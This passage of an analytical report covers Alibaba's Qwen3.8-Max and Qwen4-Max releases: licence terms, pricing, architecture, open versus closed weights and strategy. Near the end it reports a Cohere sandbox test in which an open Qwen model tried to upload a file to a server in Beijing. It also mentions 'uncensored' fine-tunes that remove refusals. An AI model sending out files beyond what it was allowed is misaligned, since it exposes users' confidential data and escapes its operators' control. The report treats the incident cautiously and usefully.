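Moonshot's licence for K3 is similar but sets the threshold for hosting companies at $20 million. A host with $30 million in revenue could therefore sell Qwen3.8 without a separate agreement but would need one for K3. Alibaba's terms are stricter in that they also cover work assistants. Alibaba sells its own, including Qoder and QwenWork, so the separate licence applies to the two kinds of business in which a user of the weights would compete with it most directly.

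The first Qwen models also came with a custom licence, Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which set a threshold of 100 million monthly users for commercial products. The later *Qwen LICENSE AGREEMENT* kept that threshold and required companies above it to request a licence. Under the 2026 terms, a consumer app of that size only has to display the model's name, unless it counts as a work assistant. The new terms are more lenient towards popular apps but stricter towards hosts and makers of assistants, many of which have far fewer than 100 million users.

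### Revenue sharing and the argument over the terms

Five days before the release, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) covered a report that Alibaba planned to take a share of large commercial users' revenue from its next open-weight model. Published accounts of the licence mention no percentage and describe only the duty to obtain a separate licence, so Alibaba would have to agree any share privately with each company. A hosting company therefore can't work out its costs from the public terms.

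There is a good case for asking large hosts to pay. Alibaba paid to train the model, while a rival that downloads it pays only to run it and can undercut Alibaba's price. Charging such companies lets Alibaba recover some of its costs while keeping the model free for researchers, individuals, small businesses and firms that use it internally. Without these terms, Alibaba might have withheld the weights, as it did with every earlier Max model.

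Forkast argues that the release is an attempt at "platform capture", because the companies most likely to threaten Alibaba's API business are the ones that must negotiate with it. Nothing in the published accounts indicates that Alibaba must grant a licence or offer every host the same price. A maker of coding tools would be asking Alibaba, a direct competitor, for permission.

eWeek goes further and suggests that any truly successful business that starts with a small Qwen model will eventually have to pay. This contradicts its own account of the exemptions. An insurer or a manufacturer can grow to any size without paying, provided it uses the model internally.

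Legal uncertainty may also discourage companies that would be allowed to use the model. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, make this point about GLM-5.3, whose licence counts the revenue of a company's "affiliates" without defining the word. Any rule based on group revenue can raise the same question of who belongs to the group. Brand and Lambert also report that Google and Meta moved to Apache 2.0 in 2026, while the leading Chinese developers became more restrictive. Companies that wanted simpler terms could still use Z.ai's older GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence.

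The hosting clause matters because most developers can benefit from a model of this size only through competition among hosts. Alibaba can decide which of the larger hosts take part and on what terms, including DigitalOcean, whose yearly revenue is far above $50 million. Smaller hosts can still compete without permission, and they can start with one server with eight B300 chips. The terms are therefore fair to most people who can run the model, but they weaken the competition that would benefit everyone else.

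### Qwen3.8-27B

Alibaba attached none of these conditions to Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model it released two days later under Apache 2.0. Companies of any size may host it, modify it or build a coding assistant on it.

The small model is also more complete than the large one. According to eWeek, it accepts images, videos and documents, and users can turn thinking off. Its context window has the same native length, 262,144 tokens, and can also be extended to about a million.

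| | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 14 August | 12 August |
| Parameters used per token | 27 billion | 95 billion |
| Size at two bytes per parameter | 54 GB | 4.8 TB |
| Images and video | Yes | No |
| Thinking | Optional | Always on |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Qwen3.8-Max License |

Ordinary developers can run Qwen 3.8 27B because it needs about a ninetieth of the memory that Qwen3.8-Max does. In the discussion *Qwen 3.8 27B*, Willison describes running a compressed 17-gigabyte version on a high-end MacBook Pro. The laptop was reasonably fast, at about 20 tokens a second, but one drawing in code took 21 minutes because 22,276 of the roughly 25,500 tokens were reasoning. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* also complains of overthinking, but calls the model easily the most capable that runs on a consumer machine. Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, six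 points below Qwen3.8-Max.

Many developers were looking forward to this model more than to the large one. Several commenters in Philpax's thread, which began two days before the 27B release, said 27B was the size they could use. One regretted that Alibaba seemed to have no plans for anything between 27 billion and 2.4 trillion parameters, and suspected the company was protecting its API sales. Qwen3.5 had included open models of 122 and 397 billion parameters, which a company could run on much less hardware than Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B needs.

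### Permanent release and missing safety tests

Alibaba can delete the download pages or choose stricter terms for later versions, but people who already have either model's files can keep running them. One commenter in Philpax's thread considered downloading the large model straight away and waiting for affordable hardware, which he expected around 2040.

This permanence solves two of the problems researchers had with the July preview. They can cite a fixed version that others can test years later, and they can run automated benchmarks on their own machines without breaking subscription rules. Companies can also keep a working system in place after Alibaba retires the hosted version.

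Publishing weights also makes mistakes harder to correct. If a hosted model turns out to help criminals, Alibaba can add a filter, block an account or withdraw the model, but none of these measures affects copies on other people's computers. Users can also train a downloaded model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Commenters in Philpax's thread were already comparing "uncensored" versions of other open models. A developer therefore has more reason to test for dangerous abilities before publishing weights than before opening an API.

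Qwen reports no safety tests on the model card for the 2.4-trillion-parameter model. None of the 31 rows in its benchmark table measures whether the model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, how easily users can get around its refusals, or whether it misbehaves when it works alone for hours. Qwen's GitHub page has no safety assessment either. vLLM, 华尔街见闻, eWeek and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* do not mention one, by Alibaba or anyone else, in their accounts of the release. Alibaba may have run tests without publishing them, but people who downloaded the model had no results to consult.

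One early result suggests that cybersecurity tests would have been worthwhile. A commenter in Philpax's thread cited a benchmark in which models looked for known vulnerabilities in real software. Qwen3.8 found 81.3% of them, the same share as Claude Opus 5, while a new DeepSeek model found 87.5%. The commenter described the difference as a single vulnerability, which implies that the set had only 16 and Qwen3.8 found 13. The commenter didn't say whether the test used the hosted or the open version. Still, a model that finds flaws about as well as Opus 5 could help both attackers and defenders. Another commenter complained that Opus 5 refuses a lot of security work. Anthropic can enforce such limits because it controls the servers, but Alibaba can't enforce any on a model that other people run.

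## From open Qwen3.8-Max to closed Qwen4-Max

Qwen3.8-Max is the only Max model whose weights Alibaba has released so far. Alibaba offered the model's September update only as a hosted model, and in November it launched the successor, Qwen4-Max, with closed weights. On 4 December it released a much smaller open Qwen4 model.

### Two releases after August

Alibaba published one more large open model that summer, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It has 125 billion parameters and uses 6 billion per token, as Constantin reported on 26 August in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (2026). It partly filled the gap between the open models of 27 billion and 2.4 trillion parameters. Willison tried a compressed version on a DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA desktop computer. He quotes Qwen describing the model as "an early preview of the architecture used in Qwen4". Developers could therefore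 study the next generation's design almost three months before Alibaba launched its largest model.

On 2 September Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max-0902, the snapshot with further training on coding and office work. Its context window stayed at one million tokens, according to TechNode's *Alibaba upgrades Qwen3.8-Max with a new 0902 snapshot* (2026).

Alibaba offered the snapshot through its own services and API, and seems never to have released the weights. In mid-November, 박 (2026) still named the August download, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, as the open version in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, a post on a Korean forum for users of the machine-learning software PyTorch. The open version was out of date three weeks after its release. API customers could get the improvements by changing a model name, while people running the download would have had to train a 2.4-trillion-parameter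 model themselves.

### Qwen4-Max

Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on Wednesday, 11 November. Developers could reach it through Token Plan, and it was also in the Qwen app, Qoder, QwenWork and QwenStudio, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026). General release followed on 16 November (TechNode, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window*, 2026). *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) wrongly dates the launch to September, when the Qwen3.8-Max snapshot came out.

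According to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026), the new model costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. Both prices are 25% below those of Qwen3.8-Max. 박 notes that Alibaba also cut the price of cached input by 70%, which helps most in long agent sessions because they reuse much of their text.

| | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|
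| New input, per million tokens | $2.00 | $1.50 |
| Cached input, per million tokens | $0.25 | About $0.075 |
| Output, per million tokens | $6.00 | $4.50 |
| Session with 1 million new, 4 million cached and 100,000 output tokens | $3.60 | $2.25 |

Qwen3.8-Max had lower token prices than its predecessor but was no cheaper to use, because it took so many more steps per task. With Qwen4-Max, Alibaba reduced token use as well as prices. On Work360, Alibaba's internal test of office tasks, Qwen4-Max used 24% to 35% fewer tokens than Qwen3.8-Max, and the average cost of a task fell 62%, from $4.43 to $1.67. Using 35% fewer tokens at a 25% lower price would cut the cost by only about half, so cheaper cached input probably accounts for much of the remaining drop.

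The saving was slightly smaller in China, where TechNode reports a fall from 26.58 to 11.16 yuan, or 58%. The old dollar and yuan figures work out to six yuan to the dollar and the new ones to nearly 6.7, so Alibaba had evidently priced Qwen3.8-Max lower in China than abroad.

Deutscher (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*, reported up to 49% lower token use on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of command-line work. Alibaba made both comparisons, but any API customer can check them against its own bills.

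### A new design at the same size

Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters in its main network, as Qwen3.8-Max does, but uses 71 billion per token instead of 95 billion. Qwen3.8-Max was an enlarged version of the Qwen3.5 design. For Qwen4, the team changed three parts of the network, which 박 describes from Alibaba's launch post:

- **Attention.** Three of every four layers still use Gated DeltaNet. In the fourth, Qwen Sparse Attention replaces full attention. A small component called an indexer first picks out the blocks of earlier text that seem relevant, and the layer then processes only those.
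- **Connections between layers.** Information passes from layer to layer along four parallel channels instead of one, and gates control what each layer reads from them and writes back.
- **N-gram embeddings.** The second layer looks up stored information about short sequences of tokens. These entries add 328 billion parameters but need hardly any computation, because the model only retrieves them.

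The team said that training finished without a loss spike, a sudden jump in the model's prediction error that can force engineers to restart from an earlier point. It also compared the base models by bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to predict one byte of text. Qwen4-Max needed about 5% to 13% fewer bits than Qwen3.8-Max, depending on the subject, and fewer than the other Chinese base models tested. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement because they don't have the base model or the internal test data.

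Alibaba was more careful about rankings than it had been in July. Its launch post gave results for 16 benchmarks, and Qwen4-Max came first on four. Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 led the other twelve. On the coding test DeepSWE 1.1, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 against 74.2 for Opus 5.5, Stan reported, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0 it scored 48.5 against 59.6 for Opus 5.5 and 67.2 for Kimi K3.1. These figures put Qwen4-Max among the leading models but don't support a claim to second place. Alibaba published them on the day of general release, so buyers could see the weak results too.

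### Closed weights were the rule

The summary line of Stan's article reads, "Unlike earlier Qwen flagships, its weights stay closed." This is wrong about most of the models Alibaba itself put at the top of its range. The company never released the weights of Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen3-Max or Qwen3.7-Max.

The line has some basis if "flagship" means the most capable model of a generation at launch. In February 2026 that was the open Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. A reader who began following Qwen that month would have seen two open flagships, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8, with closed models in between. But Max models have normally been closed, as Qwen4-Max is, and Qwen3.8-Max is the exception.

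Alibaba has not publicly explained the return to closed weights. According to 박, the launch post gave no plan for the weights of Qwen4-Max and said only that smaller models from the same generation would be open. Three days later, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave the model's size and ranked it among the world's leading models for coding and agent tasks in his prepared remarks to investors, which 中财网 printed in *阿里巴巴电话会：正使用自研芯片训练下一代新模型，AI产品年化收入已超过100亿美元* (2026). He didn't discuss its weights either, so Alibaba has not ruled out a later release.

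Alibaba did open some software for use with the model. Deutscher explains that the Qwen-Live-Delivery-Plugin lets an agent hand over a first draft quickly and improve it as the user comments. Developers can inspect the plugin, but the model runs only on Alibaba's servers.

### The first open Qwen4 model

Alibaba kept its promise about smaller models within three weeks. On 4 December it released Qwen4-35B-A3B under Apache 2.0, as 钛媒体 reported in *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B*. Qwen also published a compressed FP8 version on Hugging Face.

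The open model shares the new design and can process images. Its native context window is one million tokens, longer than that of the downloadable Qwen3.8-Max. It has 35 billion parameters in the main network and about 20 billion in n-gram embeddings, according to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026). With most parameters compressed to about three bits, it runs on a computer with 18 gigabytes of memory and 20 gigabytes of disk space. One developer got 123 tokens a second from a four-bit version on a single RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card.

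Alibaba reports that the small model scores 61.8 on DeepSWE 1.1, while Qwen3.8-Max scored 56.6 in August. If the test conditions were similar, developers can now run a model at home that beats Qwen3.8-Max on this test. The small model is still behind on work in general. Artificial Analysis gives it 25 on its Intelligence Index and gave the September snapshot of Qwen3.8-Max 34, on a version of the index that may differ slightly.

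Qwen4-35B-A3B still scored five points higher than Qwen3.8-27B, at about a sixth of the cost per task. It was also ahead of every other model with fewer than 150 billion parameters. But 智东西 reported that many developers had hoped for a new 27B model, and no Qwen4 model between 35 billion and 2.4 trillion parameters was available to download yet. *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Qwen has said more open models are coming.

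The release also promotes Alibaba's paid service. Alibaba sells hosted access to the same model on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, as 东方财富网 reported in *阿里开源Qwen4中等尺寸模型* (2026). It charges 0.4 yuan (about $0.06) per million input tokens, one twenty-fifth of the price of Qwen4-Max, so it loses little revenue when a customer runs the small model elsewhere.

### The July and November previews

Alibaba sold early access to both Max models through Token Plan before it offered an ordinary API. The two previews otherwise differed a good deal:

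| | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | 19 July to 3 August, 15 days | 11 to 16 November, 5 days |
| Access | Token Plan, Qoder, QoderWork | Token Plan, Qwen app, Qoder, QwenWork, QwenStudio |
| Price during the preview | A tenth of the standard rate, less at night | No trial discount reported |
| Details given at the start | Parameter count, input types, claim to second place | Input types, context window |
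| Benchmarks and API price | After 15 days | After 5 days |
| Promise about Max weights | "Soon" | None |
| What followed | Text-only weights on 12 August, under a restrictive licence | No Max weights by 4 December, but a 35-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0 |

The July preview gave developers much more time to get used to Alibaba's tools than the November preview, which lasted less than a week. Its price also made heavy use almost free. The shorter preview was better for companies that needed benchmarks and a token price before they could decide.

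Teams that wanted to run a Max model themselves had a reason to wait in July, though no release date. In November they no longer had a reason to wait, and could reasonably choose Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B or another company's open model straight away. Alibaba's silence in November was also less misleading than its unkept promise about Qwen2.5-Max.

The previews probably had different purposes. The 15-day sale of an unfinished model looks intended to attract users and gather feedback, while five days is about enough time to check that the servers can handle the load and to fix obvious faults. Alibaba hasn't described either preview this way.

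### Safety measures and Cohere's test

Alibaba gave more attention to safety with Qwen4-Max than it had in August, when the model card for the open weights reported no safety tests. It said it had kept training data for defensive cybersecurity, such as finding and repairing software flaws, but removed data meant to make a model better at attacks. Stan reported that Alibaba had also added safety training to reduce the risk that the model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

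These descriptions cover what Alibaba did in training, but users can't learn from them how often the finished model refuses a dangerous request or how easily someone can get around a refusal. Defence is also hard to separate from attack in the data, because both begin with finding the flaw.

Stan writes that these measures came after outside scrutiny of earlier Qwen models. In October the Canadian company Cohere reported that the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing. Cohere had been testing the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment where testers can watch what software does without letting it cause harm.

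Companies that let agents handle confidential files have good reason to take this seriously, but one reported incident doesn't establish that Alibaba trained the model to send files to China. An agent may also contact a server because of its instructions, its tools or text in its training data. Cohere sells its own models to businesses, so it benefits if they distrust a competitor, though that doesn't make its observation false. Other laboratories can download the same weights and try to repeat the test.

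Alibaba has not attributed the closed weights of Qwen4-Max to the safety measures or Cohere's report, and neither explains them well. Removing attack data and adding safety training change the weights, so a downloaded copy would keep the protection, although users could try to remove it with further training. Closing the weights wouldn't resolve concerns about files reaching China, since customers of Alibaba's hosted models already send it their prompts. Alibaba also published the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B less than six weeks after Cohere's report.

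A company could still have a safety reason to keep its strongest model closed while opening a weaker one, because it can block abusive customers only on servers it controls. Alibaba hasn't given that reason.

### What Wu told investors

Wu came closest to explaining the value of a closed model on 19 November, when he discussed whether models or applications would matter more. He said that an application without a distinctive and stronger model may struggle to keep its users, because users can easily replace one application with another when several run on the same model (陈, 2026, *阿里巴巴吴泳铭：倘若多个应用底层都使用相同模型，应用本身可替代性非常高*).

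Anyone with open weights can build an application on the same model, so Wu's argument is a reason to keep the best model closed. It also fits the August licence, which requires larger makers of AI work assistants to get Qwen's permission. But Wu was talking about applications, and he made the remark after both decisions. The remark may describe Alibaba's reasoning or only a general view of the market.

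His other statements concern money and computing capacity. According to an August headline in 陈's newspaper, Alibaba would keep investing firmly because AI was still at an early stage, but was working out how to earn money from Qwen. Its capital spending had risen 75% in the latest quarter. 饶 reported that Alibaba also raised HK$80 billion in August by selling new shares, with all the money going to AI.

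By November the cloud business was earning much more. AI-related products brought in 17.9 billion yuan in the September quarter, a rate of more than $10 billion a year and 49% of the cloud unit's recurring revenue from outside customers. Wu also repeated the target of $100 billion in external cloud revenue, this time adding a margin above 20% and specifying calendar year 2030, which confirms that the target is annual.

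The target now looks harder to reach. The figures for AI-related products imply recurring external revenue of about $22 billion a year, which would have to grow by nearly 50% a year to reach $100 billion in 2030. Yet Wu lowered his forecast of cloud growth for the coming year from 50% to between 30% and 45%, according to *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (王, 2026). 饶 reports that Wu cited new export controls on computing hardware and uncertain supplies. If growth falls within that range, Alibaba will have to grow even faster in later years, so it has a strong incentive to earn more from each unit of computing capacity.

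The part of Alibaba that develops Qwen models and runs the Qwen apps had an adjusted loss of 10.5 billion yuan in the September quarter, on revenue of 4.4 billion, which was up 51% from a year earlier. The loss had narrowed from 13.9 billion in the June quarter but was three times that of a year earlier. Alibaba attributed the yearly increase to spending on AI and the cost of running the Qwen app. The September quarter included the whole Qwen3.8-Max preview and the August launch, but the results don't show how much of the revenue came from that model.

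Alibaba hopes to lower its costs with its own chips. Qwen is already training its next model on T-Head hardware, as Global Times reported in *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). Wu told investors that designing chips and models together would keep reducing computing costs. Alibaba would gain most by running the models itself, because customers who download the weights may use another company's chips.

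### Why Alibaba sold access first

Alibaba sold Qwen3.8-Max for 24 days before releasing its weights, and three months later it withheld the weights of the successor, Qwen4-Max. An explanation that covers only the paid preview may be correct, but it can't account for Alibaba's whole strategy.

**Pressure from Beijing.** The idea that the Chinese government pressed Alibaba to open the model is speculation based on how people interpreted a social media repost. No official document or statement from Alibaba supports it. If the government wanted leading models open, it would presumably want many Chinese companies to be able to use them, and it would object when Alibaba closed the next one. The August licence is hard to reconcile with that aim because it makes larger Chinese cloud companies ask a competitor for permission. The closed Qwen4-Max is even harder to reconcile with it, unless the pressure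 applied only in the summer or Alibaba felt able to ignore it in November. The government may well favour open models in general, but that wouldn't show that it influenced this release.

**An answer to Kimi K3.** *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* presents the August weights as Alibaba's answer to Moonshot. If so, Alibaba would have had less reason to release weights later. The announcement fits this account, since it came three days after K3's and offered a model of similar size with the same promise of weights. The missing benchmarks also suggest haste. Alibaba must have started training a 2.4-trillion-parameter model well before then, but K3 could explain when it announced the model and why it promised weights.

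The licence fits this account quite well. It follows the pattern of K3's terms but sets a higher revenue threshold for hosting companies, which made Qwen3.8 slightly more attractive to them. The closed release of Qwen4-Max is harder to reconcile with a general policy of matching Moonshot, because Moonshot was still a strong competitor: Kimi K3.1 led Qwen4-Max by almost 19 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. It remains plausible that Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max as a one-time response to an unusually prominent launch.

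Alibaba may have needed a few more weeks to complete the model and settle the licence. That would explain why the preview kept changing, why the missing documents appeared with the production model, and why the weights followed nine days later. The report of a possible revenue-sharing clause came only five days before Alibaba released the weights, which suggests that the terms were still new or unsettled.

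This is the simplest explanation of the delay, and it requires no hidden motive. It doesn't explain why Alibaba charged for access in the meantime, though the company had already run hosted previews of earlier Max models. Nor does it explain why Alibaba still promised no weights for Qwen4-Max, which was finished by 16 November. Unfinished work can delay a planned release, but it wouldn't stop a company from announcing one.

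**Customers for Alibaba's own services.** Alibaba's terms are consistent with an effort to draw developers into its subscriptions and cloud. The preview cost a tenth of the normal rate and required Token Plan or Qoder. Alibaba reserved vision and built-in tools for the hosted model. The licence imposed its strictest conditions on companies that could resell the model, namely large hosts and makers of work assistants.

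Keeping Qwen4-Max's weights closed also fits Alibaba's commercial interest. Companies can't host the model elsewhere, while free models such as Qwen4-35B-A3B still introduce developers to Qwen. Commercial interest explains the restrictions better than it explains the August release of Qwen3.8-Max's weights. Alibaba had sold earlier Max models without opening them and could have done so again. Instead, it gave competitors a model that smaller hosts could build a service on without asking permission.

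Competitors can study the Qwen4 design in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba opened in August as a preview of the architecture, and in a smaller Qwen4 model it opened in December. Secrecy is therefore a weak explanation for closing Qwen4-Max, even though its design was new and Qwen3.8-Max only enlarged one that was already public. Competitors still can't get the large trained model, which is also the one Alibaba can charge most for.

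The best-supported account combines three of these explanations. Alibaba's interest in selling hosted access explains the discounted preview, the reduced download, the licence and the closed successor. Competition with Kimi K3 is the most likely reason Alibaba opened a Max model at all, and unfinished work probably explains most of the 24-day wait. K3's role is the least certain because the evidence for it is mainly timing, and no Alibaba executive has confirmed it. The case for K3's role will be much weaker if Alibaba opens a later Max model when no competitor has just released a comparable one.
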